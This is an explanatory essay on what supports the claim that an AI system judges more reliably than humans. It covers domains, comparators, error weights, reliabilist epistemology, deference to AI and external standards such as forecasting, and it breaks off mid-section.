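# Certifying AI systems as more reliable than human judges, and what grounds such a claim

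## What does it mean to say that an AI system is more reliable than human judges?

Claims that an AI system judges better than people do are now common in medicine, forecasting and legal work. A developer reports that its program diagnoses more accurately than doctors, or a research team reports that a model estimates the probability of future events more accurately than the public does. In some cases, a regulator or another outside body then certifies that the system has met a standard. The evidence needed to support such a claim depends on what the claim means, which headlines rarely make clear.

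In these comparisons, a judge is any person or system that gives verdicts on cases, such as a radiologist who reads scans or a program that reads the same scans. A judge's reliability is how often its verdicts are correct in a stated domain, with errors weighted by a stated rule.

### Reliability and consistency

Consistency is how often a judge, or a group of judges, gives the same verdict on the same case, whether or not that verdict is right. A doctor who tells every patient they are healthy is perfectly consistent, but she misses every disease.

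Real systems show a milder form of this. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 large language models as judges of which of two answers to a question is better. They showed the models each pair in both orders to test for consistency and bias. Two models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored at least 0.95 for agreement with themselves on repeat runs, where 1 is perfect, but both strongly favoured one position. Qwen chose the answer in its favoured position about 69% of the time, although each answer appeared in each position equally often. A model that always picked the first answer would get a perfect score for repeatability but be right only half the time.

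Inconsistency limits how reliable a judge can be. Suppose a judge answers the same yes-or-no questions twice and changes its verdict on 20% of them. One verdict in each conflicting pair must be wrong, so the judge's average accuracy over the two rounds cannot exceed 90%. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge that never changes its verdict can be wrong every time.

Agreement within a group is weaker evidence than it seems, because judges can make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. The usual formula for the effective number of independent observations, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), so the ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of the team's comparisons, one system looked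 significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored the shared errors.

A judge can also give steady verdicts while overlooking what matters. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited either the style of a text, which should not affect the verdict, or its substance, which should. The steadiest judges scored 0.945 for ignoring changes in style but only 0.319 for responding to changes in substance.

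Readers of this literature will find "reliable" used in several senses. Psychologists who design tests call an instrument reliable when its results repeat, and valid when it measures what it should. Engineers use the word differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and defines all four so that they do not depend on how often the system succeeds. Its score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does an agent that always fails. Engineers have good reason to measure this, but it cannot establish that a system is right more often than a person.

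### The four parts of the claim

The claim that an AI system is "more reliable than humans" can be true or false only once someone specifies the domain, the human comparator, the external standard, the margin, and the weight of each kind of error. Medical reviewers already use a similar approach. For example, the review *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* selected studies by population, test, reference standard and outcomes. A comparison with people would also need to specify the people. However, *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites a systematic review in which only a tiny fraction of the studies claiming that AI surpassed clinicians had a design that could support that conclusion.

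The domain is the range of cases and conditions the claim is supposed to cover, including how often each type of case occurs. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, treats a task as a set of instances and a distribution from which they are drawn, and asks what we should make of a chess program that beats the world champion and loses to an amateur. Let p(μ) be the share of cases of type μ and ψ(μ) the judge's success rate on them. Accuracy over the domain is the sum of p(μ)ψ(μ) across all types, so it can change with the mix of cases even if the judge does not change.

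Burden also argues that people evaluate a system to predict how it will do on future cases. A test on a narrow domain supports predictions only about that domain. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that outperformed two experienced physicians on emergency-department records from a Boston hospital. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, doubted that the model would have done as well on the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. The model also worked from text alone, whereas a doctor in the room has to take in images, sounds and the patient's manner.

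The external standard is whatever determines which verdicts were correct, independently of both the AI and the humans. For a forecast, it is the event itself. In practice, testers score verdicts against an answer key, the set of recorded answers, which may contain errors. The key can therefore differ widely from the true label, which is the correct answer to a case whether or not anyone can observe it. In dentistry, programs that look for inflammation at the root of a tooth are often scored against a key that dentists made by reading the same X-rays. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* describes a reference label that catches only 27% of the disease visible in tissue under a microscope. According to the review, the field's reporting guidelines include a description of how researchers made the key, but not whether the key is independent of the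 test.

The margin is the size of the advantage, measured in a unit that reflects the severity of each kind of error. Safety engineers routinely measure reliability this way. Rabanser and colleagues mention the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They also exclude safety from their own overall average, because a system that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still score well on it.

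### A screening example

An invented case shows how much the weights matter. Of 1,000 people who come for screening, 100 have a disease. A group of doctors and an AI system each judge all 1,000.

| | Diseased: caught | Diseased: missed | Healthy: false alarm | Healthy: cleared | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 | 93.5% |
| AI | 95 | 5 | 72 | 828 | 92.3% |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a judge catches, which is 80% for the doctors and 95% for the AI. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that a judge clears, which is 855 of 900 (95%) for the doctors and 828 of 900 (92%) for the AI. So the AI has higher sensitivity but lower specificity, and the doctors have higher overall accuracy.

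Plain accuracy, however, treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad. Let m be the harm from a miss and f the harm from a false alarm. The doctors' errors do 20m + 45f of harm in total, and the AI's do 5m + 72f. The AI's errors do less harm when 15m is greater than 27f, that is, when a miss is more than 1.8 times as harmful as a false alarm. Most people would put the ratio far above that for a cancer that kills without early treatment, but they might not for a slow condition whose follow-up is a risky biopsy. Two people who accept every number in the table can therefore reasonably disagree about which judge is more reliable.

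The threshold also depends on how common the disease is. If only 10 people in 1,000 are ill and both judges' sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the AI catches 1.5 more cases than the doctors on average but raises about 30 more false alarms. A miss then has to be more than 19.8 times as bad as a false alarm for the AI to be the better choice. If more than one person in six is ill, the AI is better even on plain accuracy. But a judge who clears everybody is right 90% of the time in the original group and 99% of the time in the healthier one. This is why *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review of programs that analyze recordings of children's breathing, asks for the full table of hits, misses, false alarms and clearances. Many of the studies it covers did not report enough figures to build one.

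### Which humans?

The comparator is the group of people testers compare the AI with, and the human baseline is that group's measured performance on the test. A system may do better than one comparator and worse than another.

Chess programs meet the highest standard, which is to outperform the best human. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a chess program an expected win rate of 98.8% against the strongest human player of all time. A system that beats the best player presumably beats other players too, though Burden's puzzle about the amateur is a reason not to assume so.

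Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found that the "superhuman" scores of the language programs of that time rested on loosely defined human baselines. SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tests, had a single row for human performance. On one test, the human score was an average over individual annotators, none of them a lexicographer. On most of the others, it was the majority vote of five crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) charts more recent results with baselines at least as mixed. One row uses doctors without a search engine, and another uses a flat 100%, on the ground that people routinely do the task. The paper rightly warns against comparing scores across rows.

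*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing an AI's general abilities with those of a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and work under the same conditions as the AI. That is reasonable for everyday reasoning, but on a medical question most of the sample would have no medical training, so the standard would be too low. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the single human figure with a scale based on the share p of the world's population who could answer a given question. The level of the question is −log p in a suitable base. In base 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2. With this scale, evaluators can report that a system exceeds typical people but falls short of the most able.

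A panel is usually harder to beat than its members. If three doctors are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. An AI system that is right 85% of the time is therefore more reliable than any of the doctors alone but less reliable than their majority vote. Doctors who make the same mistakes gain less from voting, for the reason Hossain and colleagues give. Forecasting researchers often use a group's combined judgment as the benchmark. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that recent studies define "superforecaster level" as the combined prediction of a group of expert forecasters.

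How an AI system compares with human judges also depends on the tools the humans can use. Microsoft's MAI-DxO is software that directs language models to act as a panel of physicians, ask questions and order tests. In 2025 Microsoft announced that the system had correctly diagnosed 85.5% of a set of difficult cases, against 20% for 21 experienced physicians. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the study had restricted the physicians' access to textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues, all of which doctors use at work. The version that *Science* published in October 2026 instead compared the system with general physicians using textbooks and the internet, according to *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). These doctors scored 36.1% and the system 83.2%, which narrowed the gap from about 65 points to 47.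 The tools may not explain all of the rise in the doctors' score, because the two rounds may have differed in other ways.

### What certification adds

Microsoft chose the cases, built the system and announced the result. Most such claims begin this way, and there is nothing improper in it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which examines claims about human-level general AI, points out that a claimant who picks the benchmark both writes the test and certifies the result. The paper treats this as a problem, but not as evidence that the result is false. It also observes that a claimant can widen or narrow the set of tasks after the fact.

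Certification is a statement by a body other than the developer that a system met a stated standard under stated conditions. That body has less reason to overstate the system's performance, and the developer cannot quietly revise the terms of the claim. A certificate need not mention human performance. If it attests a sensitivity of at least 90%, it supports "better than doctors" only if somebody has also measured doctors on comparable cases. According to Rabanser and colleagues, certification in aviation or nuclear power also requires consistent behaviour and limits on the severity of failures. A system could therefore be right more often than any human and still not qualify.

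### Rewriting a headline

The title of International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) ends with "Than Real Doctors". This claim can't be tested as stated because it doesn't specify which doctors, which patients or how much better. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) is more specific, since it partly specifies the doctors ("generalist") and the cases ("complex diagnoses").

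The remaining parts are in the descriptions of the study. The cases come from a set of 304 in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. As *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Microsoft's paper on the test, explains, the doctor or the AI starts from a short summary and has to ask a second program for every further finding. *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) gives the scores, along with those for a second domain, 325 emergency-department cases, where the lead was smaller, at 80.3% against 46.8%. A version of the headline that another team could check, and perhaps refute, would run as follows:

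In simulated work-ups of difficult cases from a set of 304 in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO reaches the published diagnosis 83.2% of the time, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who may consult textbooks and the internet. Every wrong diagnosis counts the same in this comparison.

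## Why would a record of right answers justify ranking an AI above human judges?

The rewritten headline about MAI-DxO reports how a system and a group of physicians did on closed cases. Ranking the system above the physicians goes further, because it also bears on whose diagnosis to believe next time. Epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, has a theory of how past success can support such a ranking.

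### Reliable processes

Process reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. A woman who recognizes a friend across the street has a justified belief because eyesight usually gets such things right, even if she knows nothing about how eyes work. A man who picks a racehorse by its name isn't justified in believing it will win, even if it does.

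The theory suits comparisons between people and machines because it sets no conditions on what a judge is made of or how it reasons. If believing a program's diagnoses produces a true belief nine times in ten, and believing a doctor's produces one eight times in ten, the program gives its users better justification in that domain. Reliability is a tendency, and a record of right answers is only evidence of it, just as a long run of heads is evidence that a coin is biased.

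Outranking human judges does not by itself justify believing a system's answers. In both rounds of Microsoft's study, the physicians got most cases wrong, so a system could have outranked them and still been wrong more often than right. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that a reliable process must at least produce more true beliefs than false ones, and far more when errors would do serious harm. In a well-known example they use, a man remembers that his bank opens on Saturdays and plans to deposit a check then. Most people would say he knows the bank will be open if missing the deposit would cost him a small fine, but would expect him to check the hours first if it would be a disaster. Philosophers dispute whether the stakes affect what he knows, but either way, a system that is more reliable than doctors may still not be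 reliable enough to use.

### Reliability without inspection

Nobody can trace in full how a large neural network arrives at a particular output. Durán's *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* extends Goldman's theory to such programs, and the resulting view is called computational reliabilism. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines it as the view that a person is justified in accepting the output of a computational process as adequate for a task if and only if the process is reliable for that task. Evidence of reliability comes from what Durán calls reliability indicators, which people can check without following the calculation.

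He groups the indicators into three types. Technical indicators concern how developers collected the data and how they designed, tested and maintained the program. They include validation against observed outcomes and the past performance of the same methods elsewhere. Scientific indicators concern whether people with relevant expertise helped to build the program, and whether it incorporates accepted theories or gives results that scientists can check against them. Social indicators concern how the scientific community debates the program and decides how much evidence to demand before accepting its results.

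Durán's main example is BenevolentAI, a program that researchers used to search for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19. It identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug. The search method had worked in similar projects, and the result fitted what biologists knew about how the virus enters cells. Other researchers then objected in print that the drug could weaken the body's antiviral defences, and the two groups debated how much that mattered.

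Durán treats a record of right answers as one indicator of reliability among many, none of which guarantees it on its own. He leaves open how to weigh the indicators when they conflict. If a program has the better record but the doctors' methods have firmer scientific backing, his theory has no rule for deciding which is more reliable.

Durán does not require transparency, meaning access to the inner workings that produced an output. For many programs, no person or group could identify all the relevant steps. Even when someone can, knowing how a program reached its answer does not show that the answer is right. His example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell "criminal" from "non-criminal" faces. They used about 1,850 identity photos, some 730 of which showed people who were wanted by the police or had been convicted. The program scored 0.954 on a standard measure,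 the area under the ROC curve. Durán treats this as being right about 95% of the time, but it is actually the chance that the program rates a random "criminal" photo as more criminal than a random "non-criminal" one. He argues that someone could list every distance and curve the program measured and still have no reason to believe that a person with those features is a criminal. The program had no connection to any accepted theory of crime.

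The example shows less than Durán claims. He presents it as a case in which high accuracy fails to justify belief, but he also doubts that the program would do as well on a larger and more varied set of photos. If it would not, it was never reliable, and plain process reliabilism already implies that its outputs do not justify belief. The answer key also recorded convictions and police searches, which are not the same as criminality. The case therefore gives good reason to distrust a test score that nobody can connect to other knowledge, but it does not show that we would be unjustified in believing a judge who really was right 95% of the time.

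Critics say that the theory gives up too much by setting transparency aside. The philosopher Ramón Alvarado argues that people need some knowledge of a program's internal properties to see where errors could come from. Schmidt and Blatt agree, and ask developers to supply a "construction model" that lists the main components, the crucial design choices and the problems they foresee. Ferrario and colleagues reply that access to a program's internals can be an optional source of evidence, and that monitoring can catch failures. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a construction model contains far less than a full account of how a network computes, and neither side thinks a good record is worthless without one.

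### The generality problem

Process reliabilism faces a long-standing difficulty that philosophers call the generality problem. The process behind any verdict belongs to many types, which have different success rates. If a program labels a photo of a face as male, accepting that label is an instance of trusting the program, of trusting it about well-lit photos, and of trusting it about white men. A process reliabilist needs to say which type's success rate counts.

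An AI can rank above or below a human judge depending on which cases are counted. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classified faces by gender. Accuracy was around 99% for white men and as low as 65.3% for the group with the worst results. Suppose a person doing the same task is right 95% of the time for both groups. A program with those accuracies is more reliable than the person for white men and much less reliable for the other group. If the photos come only from these two groups, the program is more accurate overall only when white men make up more than about 88% of them. A user deciding which judge to believe about a photo of a white man could reasonably want the figure for white men, whatever the overall ranking.

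Most proposed solutions classify processes by what goes on in the believer's mind. They don't help here, because a user who sees only the program's output always reads the label and believes it, so all her beliefs fall under one broad type. James Beebe proposed in 2004 that we should keep dividing a type as long as some factor affects its success rate, but this makes the types too narrow. Jack Lyons gives the example of a person who multiplies numbers by adding them. The method almost always gives the wrong answer, but the type "multiplying by adding when both numbers are 2" has a perfect record. If we may always divide further, we end up with types whose beliefs are all true or all false, and every lucky answer counts as the product of a reliable process.

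### The range of cases that counts

A recent proposal keeps the broad type but measures its reliability over a narrower range of cases. In its example, a user who cannot see an image learns from a program that it contains a dog. The program was right more than 90% of the time in its developers' tests, but it would be very unreliable over all possible inputs. Most possible images are meaningless static, and a slight alteration to the pixels has led a program to label a yellow bus as an ostrich. Alcorn and colleagues found in 2019 that an image classifier got 97% of the possible poses of certain vehicles wrong, including an overturned school bus that it labelled a snowplow. If reliability had to hold over every input, nobody could form a justified belief from such a program, which is hard to accept given how well these programs do on the inputs they usually receive.

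The proposal restricts the range by content and by similarity. If the program outputs "dog", the relevant cases are those in which it outputs "dog" and those in which "dog" would have been the correct answer, so that missed dogs count against it too. Of these, only cases whose inputs resemble the actual input matter. One existing way to measure resemblance is to take the difference between two inputs on each variable, divide it by how much that variable typically varies, and add up the results:

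d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here xₖ is the value of variable k, and MADₖ is its median absolute deviation, a measure of spread. On a loan application, this stops a difference of a few hundred dollars in income from outweighing a difference of thirty years in age. Only plausible variations count, so the range includes a face in different lighting but not a face with a third eye.

Two further conditions rule out easy or lucky successes. Evaluators must choose the range without regard to how well the judge does in it, and make it reasonably large, which excludes the multiplication trick. The success must also not be accidental. David Henderson and Terry Horgan imagine Fortuna, who has seen only one barn, a yellow one, and now takes every yellow building for a barn. She happens to be in a district where all the yellow buildings are barns and the rest are painted facades, so her record there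 is perfect, but only by luck. A program that does well on inputs like those its developers trained it on is not lucky in this way.

Measuring reliability under normal conditions has two problems. The training data may leave out conditions that everyone would call normal, as the vehicle tests showed, and designers may intend their system to do far more, or far less, than it can. The similarity proposal avoids both problems and explains how a program can justify belief about one face but not another. However, it does not specify how much similarity is enough, and it leaves the account of non-accidental success to later work. An evaluator could widen or narrow the range that counts as similar until the AI came out ahead. A fair ranking therefore requires the evaluator to fix the range before seeing the results and to apply the same range to the human judges.

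Place and time also limit the range over which a system is reliable. Durán describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, as reliable only locally. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the local clinicians' best judgment. Since this measures agreement with local doctors rather than correctness, part of the drop may reflect differences in medical practice. Over time, a program can stop being reliable because conditions change. Programs that had accurately predicted demand for products failed when the pandemic changed what people bought.

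### Does a more reliable judge have to understand?

Some philosophers think that no record of right answers could put an AI above a human expert. In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini argue that AI systems lack the intellectual abilities and the relation to understanding that expertise requires. They draw on virtue epistemology, which evaluates beliefs by the abilities and intellectual character of the believer. An expert physician, for example, knows which diagnosis is likely and also understands why it fits the symptoms. They argue that a person who has successfully made an AI system part of her own thinking can form a hybrid agent with it, and that this agent can be an expert. According to IBME's *New Publication*, a summary from Ferrario's institute in Zurich, the paper does allow AI systems "weak authority" in certain contexts.

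In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) answer a similar objection from the philosopher Boisseau. They say that people who compare AI with human experts need only claim that AI can be a source of epistemic authority, meaning one whose verdicts deserve special weight, and need not claim that it is an expert. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) favours functionalist accounts, on which being in a better position to supply reliable information is enough for authority. He adopts a definition of authority as relative to a person and a domain, so a system could be an authority for a patient but not for a specialist.

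On most accounts, testimony requires an intention to communicate, which present AI systems probably lack. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) proposes that philosophers treat AI systems as if they were human testifiers when asking questions such as when to defer, without redefining testimony. The comparison works like a scientific model, so nobody has to credit the system with a mind.

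The reply succeeds for the comparative claim that the AI is right more often in this domain. That claim is about success rates, so it can be true of a judge that understands nothing. Nobody credits understanding to the simple statistical formulas that psychologists began comparing with clinicians in the 1950s. Lange goes further and argues that we should reject accounts that require an authority to have beliefs, because AI systems intuitively seem to serve as authorities already. The ranking does not depend on this further argument, which is weaker because his opponents do not share the intuition.

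The objection does show that a record of right answers supports a ranking only for the question that was tested. Durán discusses a program that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The prediction was statistically accurate for the patients in the records. But physicians assumed that the score compared patients who received the same care, when the recorded outcomes reflected different care for different patients. A physician who used the score to send asthma patients home could do great harm. Someone who understands pneumonia has a reason to question what the prediction measures, but a tally of correct predictions provides no such reason.

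### What the ranking licenses in a single case

Suppose that an AI is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases and a doctor is right in 80%, and that their errors are independent. Out of 100 cases, on average, both are right in 72 and both are wrong in 2. The AI alone is right in 18, and the doctor alone is right in 8. They therefore disagree in 26 cases, and the AI is right in 18 of those, or 69%. If a is the AI's accuracy and h is the doctor's, the AI's share of the disagreements is

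a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

When an AI and a human judge disagree on yes-or-no cases, the AI is right more than half the time whenever it is more accurate overall. Suppose the AI is right in 90 cases out of 100 and the human in 80. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 2 cases and they disagree in 26, of which the AI is right in 18, or 69%. If both are wrong in 5 cases instead, they disagree in only 20, and the AI is right in 15, or 75%. But their agreement is then weaker evidence, because they are right in about 94% of the cases where they agree instead of 97%.

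These figures support what Lange calls the track-record argument, which he traces to the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. A patient who always follows the AI will be right in 90 cases out of 100, compared with 85 for one who tosses a coin whenever the AI and the doctor disagree, and 80 for one who always follows the doctor. Following the AI only some of the time when they disagree therefore lowers accuracy. Zagzebski concludes that the verdict of a better source should replace one's own reasons for and against a belief rather than be weighed alongside them. Lange calls the AI version of this view AI preemptionism.

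Replacing the doctor with the AI loses useful information, however. A patient who considers only the AI's verdict will be 90% confident in it every time. If she also considers the doctor's, she can be 97% confident in the AI's verdict when the two agree but only 69% confident when they disagree. That difference could matter a great deal before an operation.

The doctor's opinion can also change the decision. Suppose that 100 people out of 1,000 have a disease, that the AI correctly classifies 90% of the ill and 90% of the healthy, that the doctor correctly classifies 80% of each, and that their errors are again independent. The AI flags 90 people whom the doctor clears, and only 18 of them are ill. Counting people as ill only when both judges flag them gives 954 right answers, compared with 900 for the AI alone. But this rule misses 28 ill people, while the AI alone misses 10, so the AI alone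 is better if a miss is more than four times as harmful as a false alarm. A defender of replacement can fairly reply that few users know these rates, and that those who adjust by feel may do worse than those who follow the AI.

Lange objects to replacement on other grounds. An AI may not have considered everything its user knows, and its good record can make people assume that it has. Systems that shape what people read can entrench their own authority. And a doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained output loses her grounds for the belief and gets no others in return. He proposes that an AI's verdict should count as one reason among the user's others, albeit a weighty one. The user should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

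- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

In an ordinary case where none of the four conditions holds, Lange's total evidence view tells the user to believe the AI, just as replacement does. This makes it closer to replacement than its name suggests. Unlike replacement, though, it requires the user to keep using enough of her own knowledge to notice when a condition does hold. Lange thinks this will also help human experts keep their skills.

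The same arithmetic shows when his exceptions improve accuracy. Two doctors who are each right 80% of the time are individually less reliable than the AI. But if their errors are independent and they both disagree with it, they are right 64% of the time, so together they can count as a comparable authority. Or suppose a single doctor knows something the AI did not take into account in 10 of the 26 disagreements, and she is right in 6 of those 10. Overriding the AI only in those 10 cases raises accuracy from 90% to 92%, but overriding it in all 26 lowers accuracy to 80%.

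Lange thinks that few current systems qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks, and some way for users to notice when one of the four conditions applies. Meeting these requirements is much harder than outscoring a group of humans. He thinks narrow medical-imaging programs with rigorous clinical validation come closest.

### When a person and an AI work together

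The better judge may also be a combination. Researchers speak of human-AI complementarity when a person assisted by an AI makes fewer errors than either would alone. If L stands for the error of each, the gain from working together is

Δ = min(L_human, L_AI) − L_team

and complementarity means that Δ is above zero. In the screening example, the AI's error rate is 10%, and the rule that requires both judges to flag a person has an error rate of 4.6%, so the gain is 5.4 percentage points.

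Ferrario and colleagues argue that a history of such gains is evidence that the joint process is reliable, which gives a patient or regulator a reason to accept its results. A process can be reliable without these gains, since a person who defers to a flawless AI cannot improve on it. Gains also don't guarantee reliability, because two poor judges may do slightly better together and still be poor. Ferrario and colleagues also ask whether the gain justifies the resources used, and call complementarity efficient when Δ divided by the resources spent on working together exceeds a threshold that the institution has set and defended. In the screening example, the doctor examines only the 180 people the AI flags. This prevents 54 errors, or 0.3 per extra examination, which a hospital can compare with what else its doctors could do in that time.

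Actual teams have often done worse than such calculations suggest. Ferrario and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people with AI assistance frequently beat people alone. On average, though, they did not beat the better of the person and the AI, and on prediction tasks they did significantly worse. Showing people explanations or the system's confidence did not reliably help. These results predate the current generation of systems, but they lend support to the track-record argument's case against half-measures. They are also a problem for Lange, whose view relies on users recognizing when their own reasons should count.

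Schmidt and Blatt argue that the reliability that justifies a belief belongs to the whole process, including the person who interprets the output. They describe a rescue robot whose screen may show "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The robot also has a radiation map, which is designed to detect radiation from solid objects. A police officer who doesn't know this could walk into a contaminated laboratory that the map shows as safe. The program's success rate is the same whoever uses it, but an informed user forms more reliable beliefs from its output than a novice does.

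## What can serve as an external standard for both?

Every success rate in these arguments depends on an external standard, and some standards rely on human judgment far more than others. A standard is independent to the extent that the people in the comparison, and others with the same training, did not help produce its answers.

### From later events to blind preference

Later events are the most independent standard in common use. When a forecaster gives a bill a 70% chance of passing by June, the legislature decides the outcome, whatever any forecaster thinks. Events are still an imperfect standard. Some questions cannot be scored fairly. Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting tournaments, annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament for AI programs. A prediction can also cause its own outcome, as when lenders hear that a firm will fail and call in their loans. And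 a record of events may measure the wrong thing, as the police records behind the "criminal" faces program did.

Checked proofs and wins in games are also largely independent of both human and AI judges. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. This establishes whether the conclusion follows, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. The rules of chess determine who won a game, but a win measures the player only against that opponent.

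Physical tests can also serve as an external standard. A biopsy can settle whether a shadow on a scan was cancer, independently of how radiologists read the scan. But a pathologist has to interpret the tissue, and the needle can miss the tumour.

An official key is a set of answers that an institution has adopted as correct, such as the marking scheme of a licensing exam or the published diagnoses in Microsoft's study. The people who write it usually belong to the profession being tested, and they can make mistakes or fall behind new research.

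A panel of experts can serve as the standard by grading the answers directly. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, had thirty reviewers grade anonymized solutions by five AI systems to ten problems. The best system solved nine. The reviewers also graded exposition and the citation of earlier work, which a proof assistant cannot do. A panel establishes what informed people accept after careful review, but its members can all miss the same gap in an argument. This problem is worse if the answer key consists of votes by the same kind of people who set the human baseline.

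Checking a verdict against a written guideline shows only whether it follows the guideline, not whether it is correct. In 2000, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents to keep peanuts from infants at high risk of allergy until age three. A trial published in 2015 found that giving such infants peanut early cut peanut allergy by about 80%. Grading against the guideline in 2001 would have penalized a system for correctly recommending early peanut.

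Blind preference is the least independent standard. People see two answers without knowing who wrote them and choose the one they like better. This prevents prejudice for or against machines, but it shows only which answer people prefer, and they may prefer a long, confident answer to a correct one.

A standard can be independent without being relevant. For example, five-year survival is independent of every radiologist, but it is a poor test of whether a patient's scan showed a tumour, because treatment also affects survival.

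### Formulas against clinicians

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, on outcomes such as success in training, response to psychiatric treatment and return to prison. In all but one, the formula did as well as the clinicians or better. In a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, counsellors interviewed university freshmen, studied their files and predicted their grades. A clerk did at least as well by putting each student's high school rank and aptitude score into an equation.

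In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a much larger analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. In an earlier tally of 136 studies, Grove and Meehl found that the formula was clearly better than the clinicians in 64, about equal in 64 and clearly worse in 8. In most of those eight, the clinicians had information that the formula lacked.

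The result is strong because it recurs across many domains and kinds of clinician. It is also less sweeping than its reputation, since clinicians did comparably well in about half of the studies. Some studies scored both sides against a diagnosis by other clinicians rather than a later event, which puts those studies further down the ordering.

### Why a model of an expert can beat the expert

Lewis Goldberg reported in 1970 that simple models of psychologists' judgments were, on average, slightly more accurate than the psychologists themselves. He had 29 clinical psychologists judge from personality-test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, he then fitted a weighted sum of the scores that predicted that psychologist's judgments. He did not use the patients' hospital diagnoses to fit these models. The psychologists' judgments had an average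 correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The models averaged 0.31.

The explanation is random error. An expert may weigh the evidence sensibly on the whole but give too much weight to one score on Monday and too little on Tuesday. A model that captures her average policy leaves the fluctuations out. Let m be the correlation between the model and the truth, R the correlation between the expert and her own model, and e the correlation between the truth and her departures from the model. The expert's own correlation with the truth is then

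V = Rm + √(1 − R²) · e

If her departures are just noise, e is zero and V is smaller than m. With R = 0.8 and m = 0.5, for example, the expert scores 0.4 and her model scores 0.5. She can match it only if her departures reflect knowledge missing from the model, such as something she noticed in the patient's manner. In this example, e would have to be about 0.17.

Removing noise does not remove bias, so if a psychologist regularly overrates one symptom, her model will too. The psychologists' expertise also contributed little to the models' accuracy. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed in 1974 that random weights with the right signs did nearly as well on Goldberg's data, at 0.30, and equal weights did better, at 0.34. A formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves reached 0.46. Much of the models' advantage over the psychologists came from using relevant information consistently.

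### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting is the cleanest current test of people against AI, because the answers depend on future events and nobody can know them in advance. Organizers fix the questions, the deadlines and the rules for what counts as a yes. Earlier studies often tested AI on past events, whose outcomes could have leaked into its training data or search results. Metaculus began running tournaments on live questions in 2024 partly to avoid this, and hid the professionals' forecasts from the AI programs to prevent copying.

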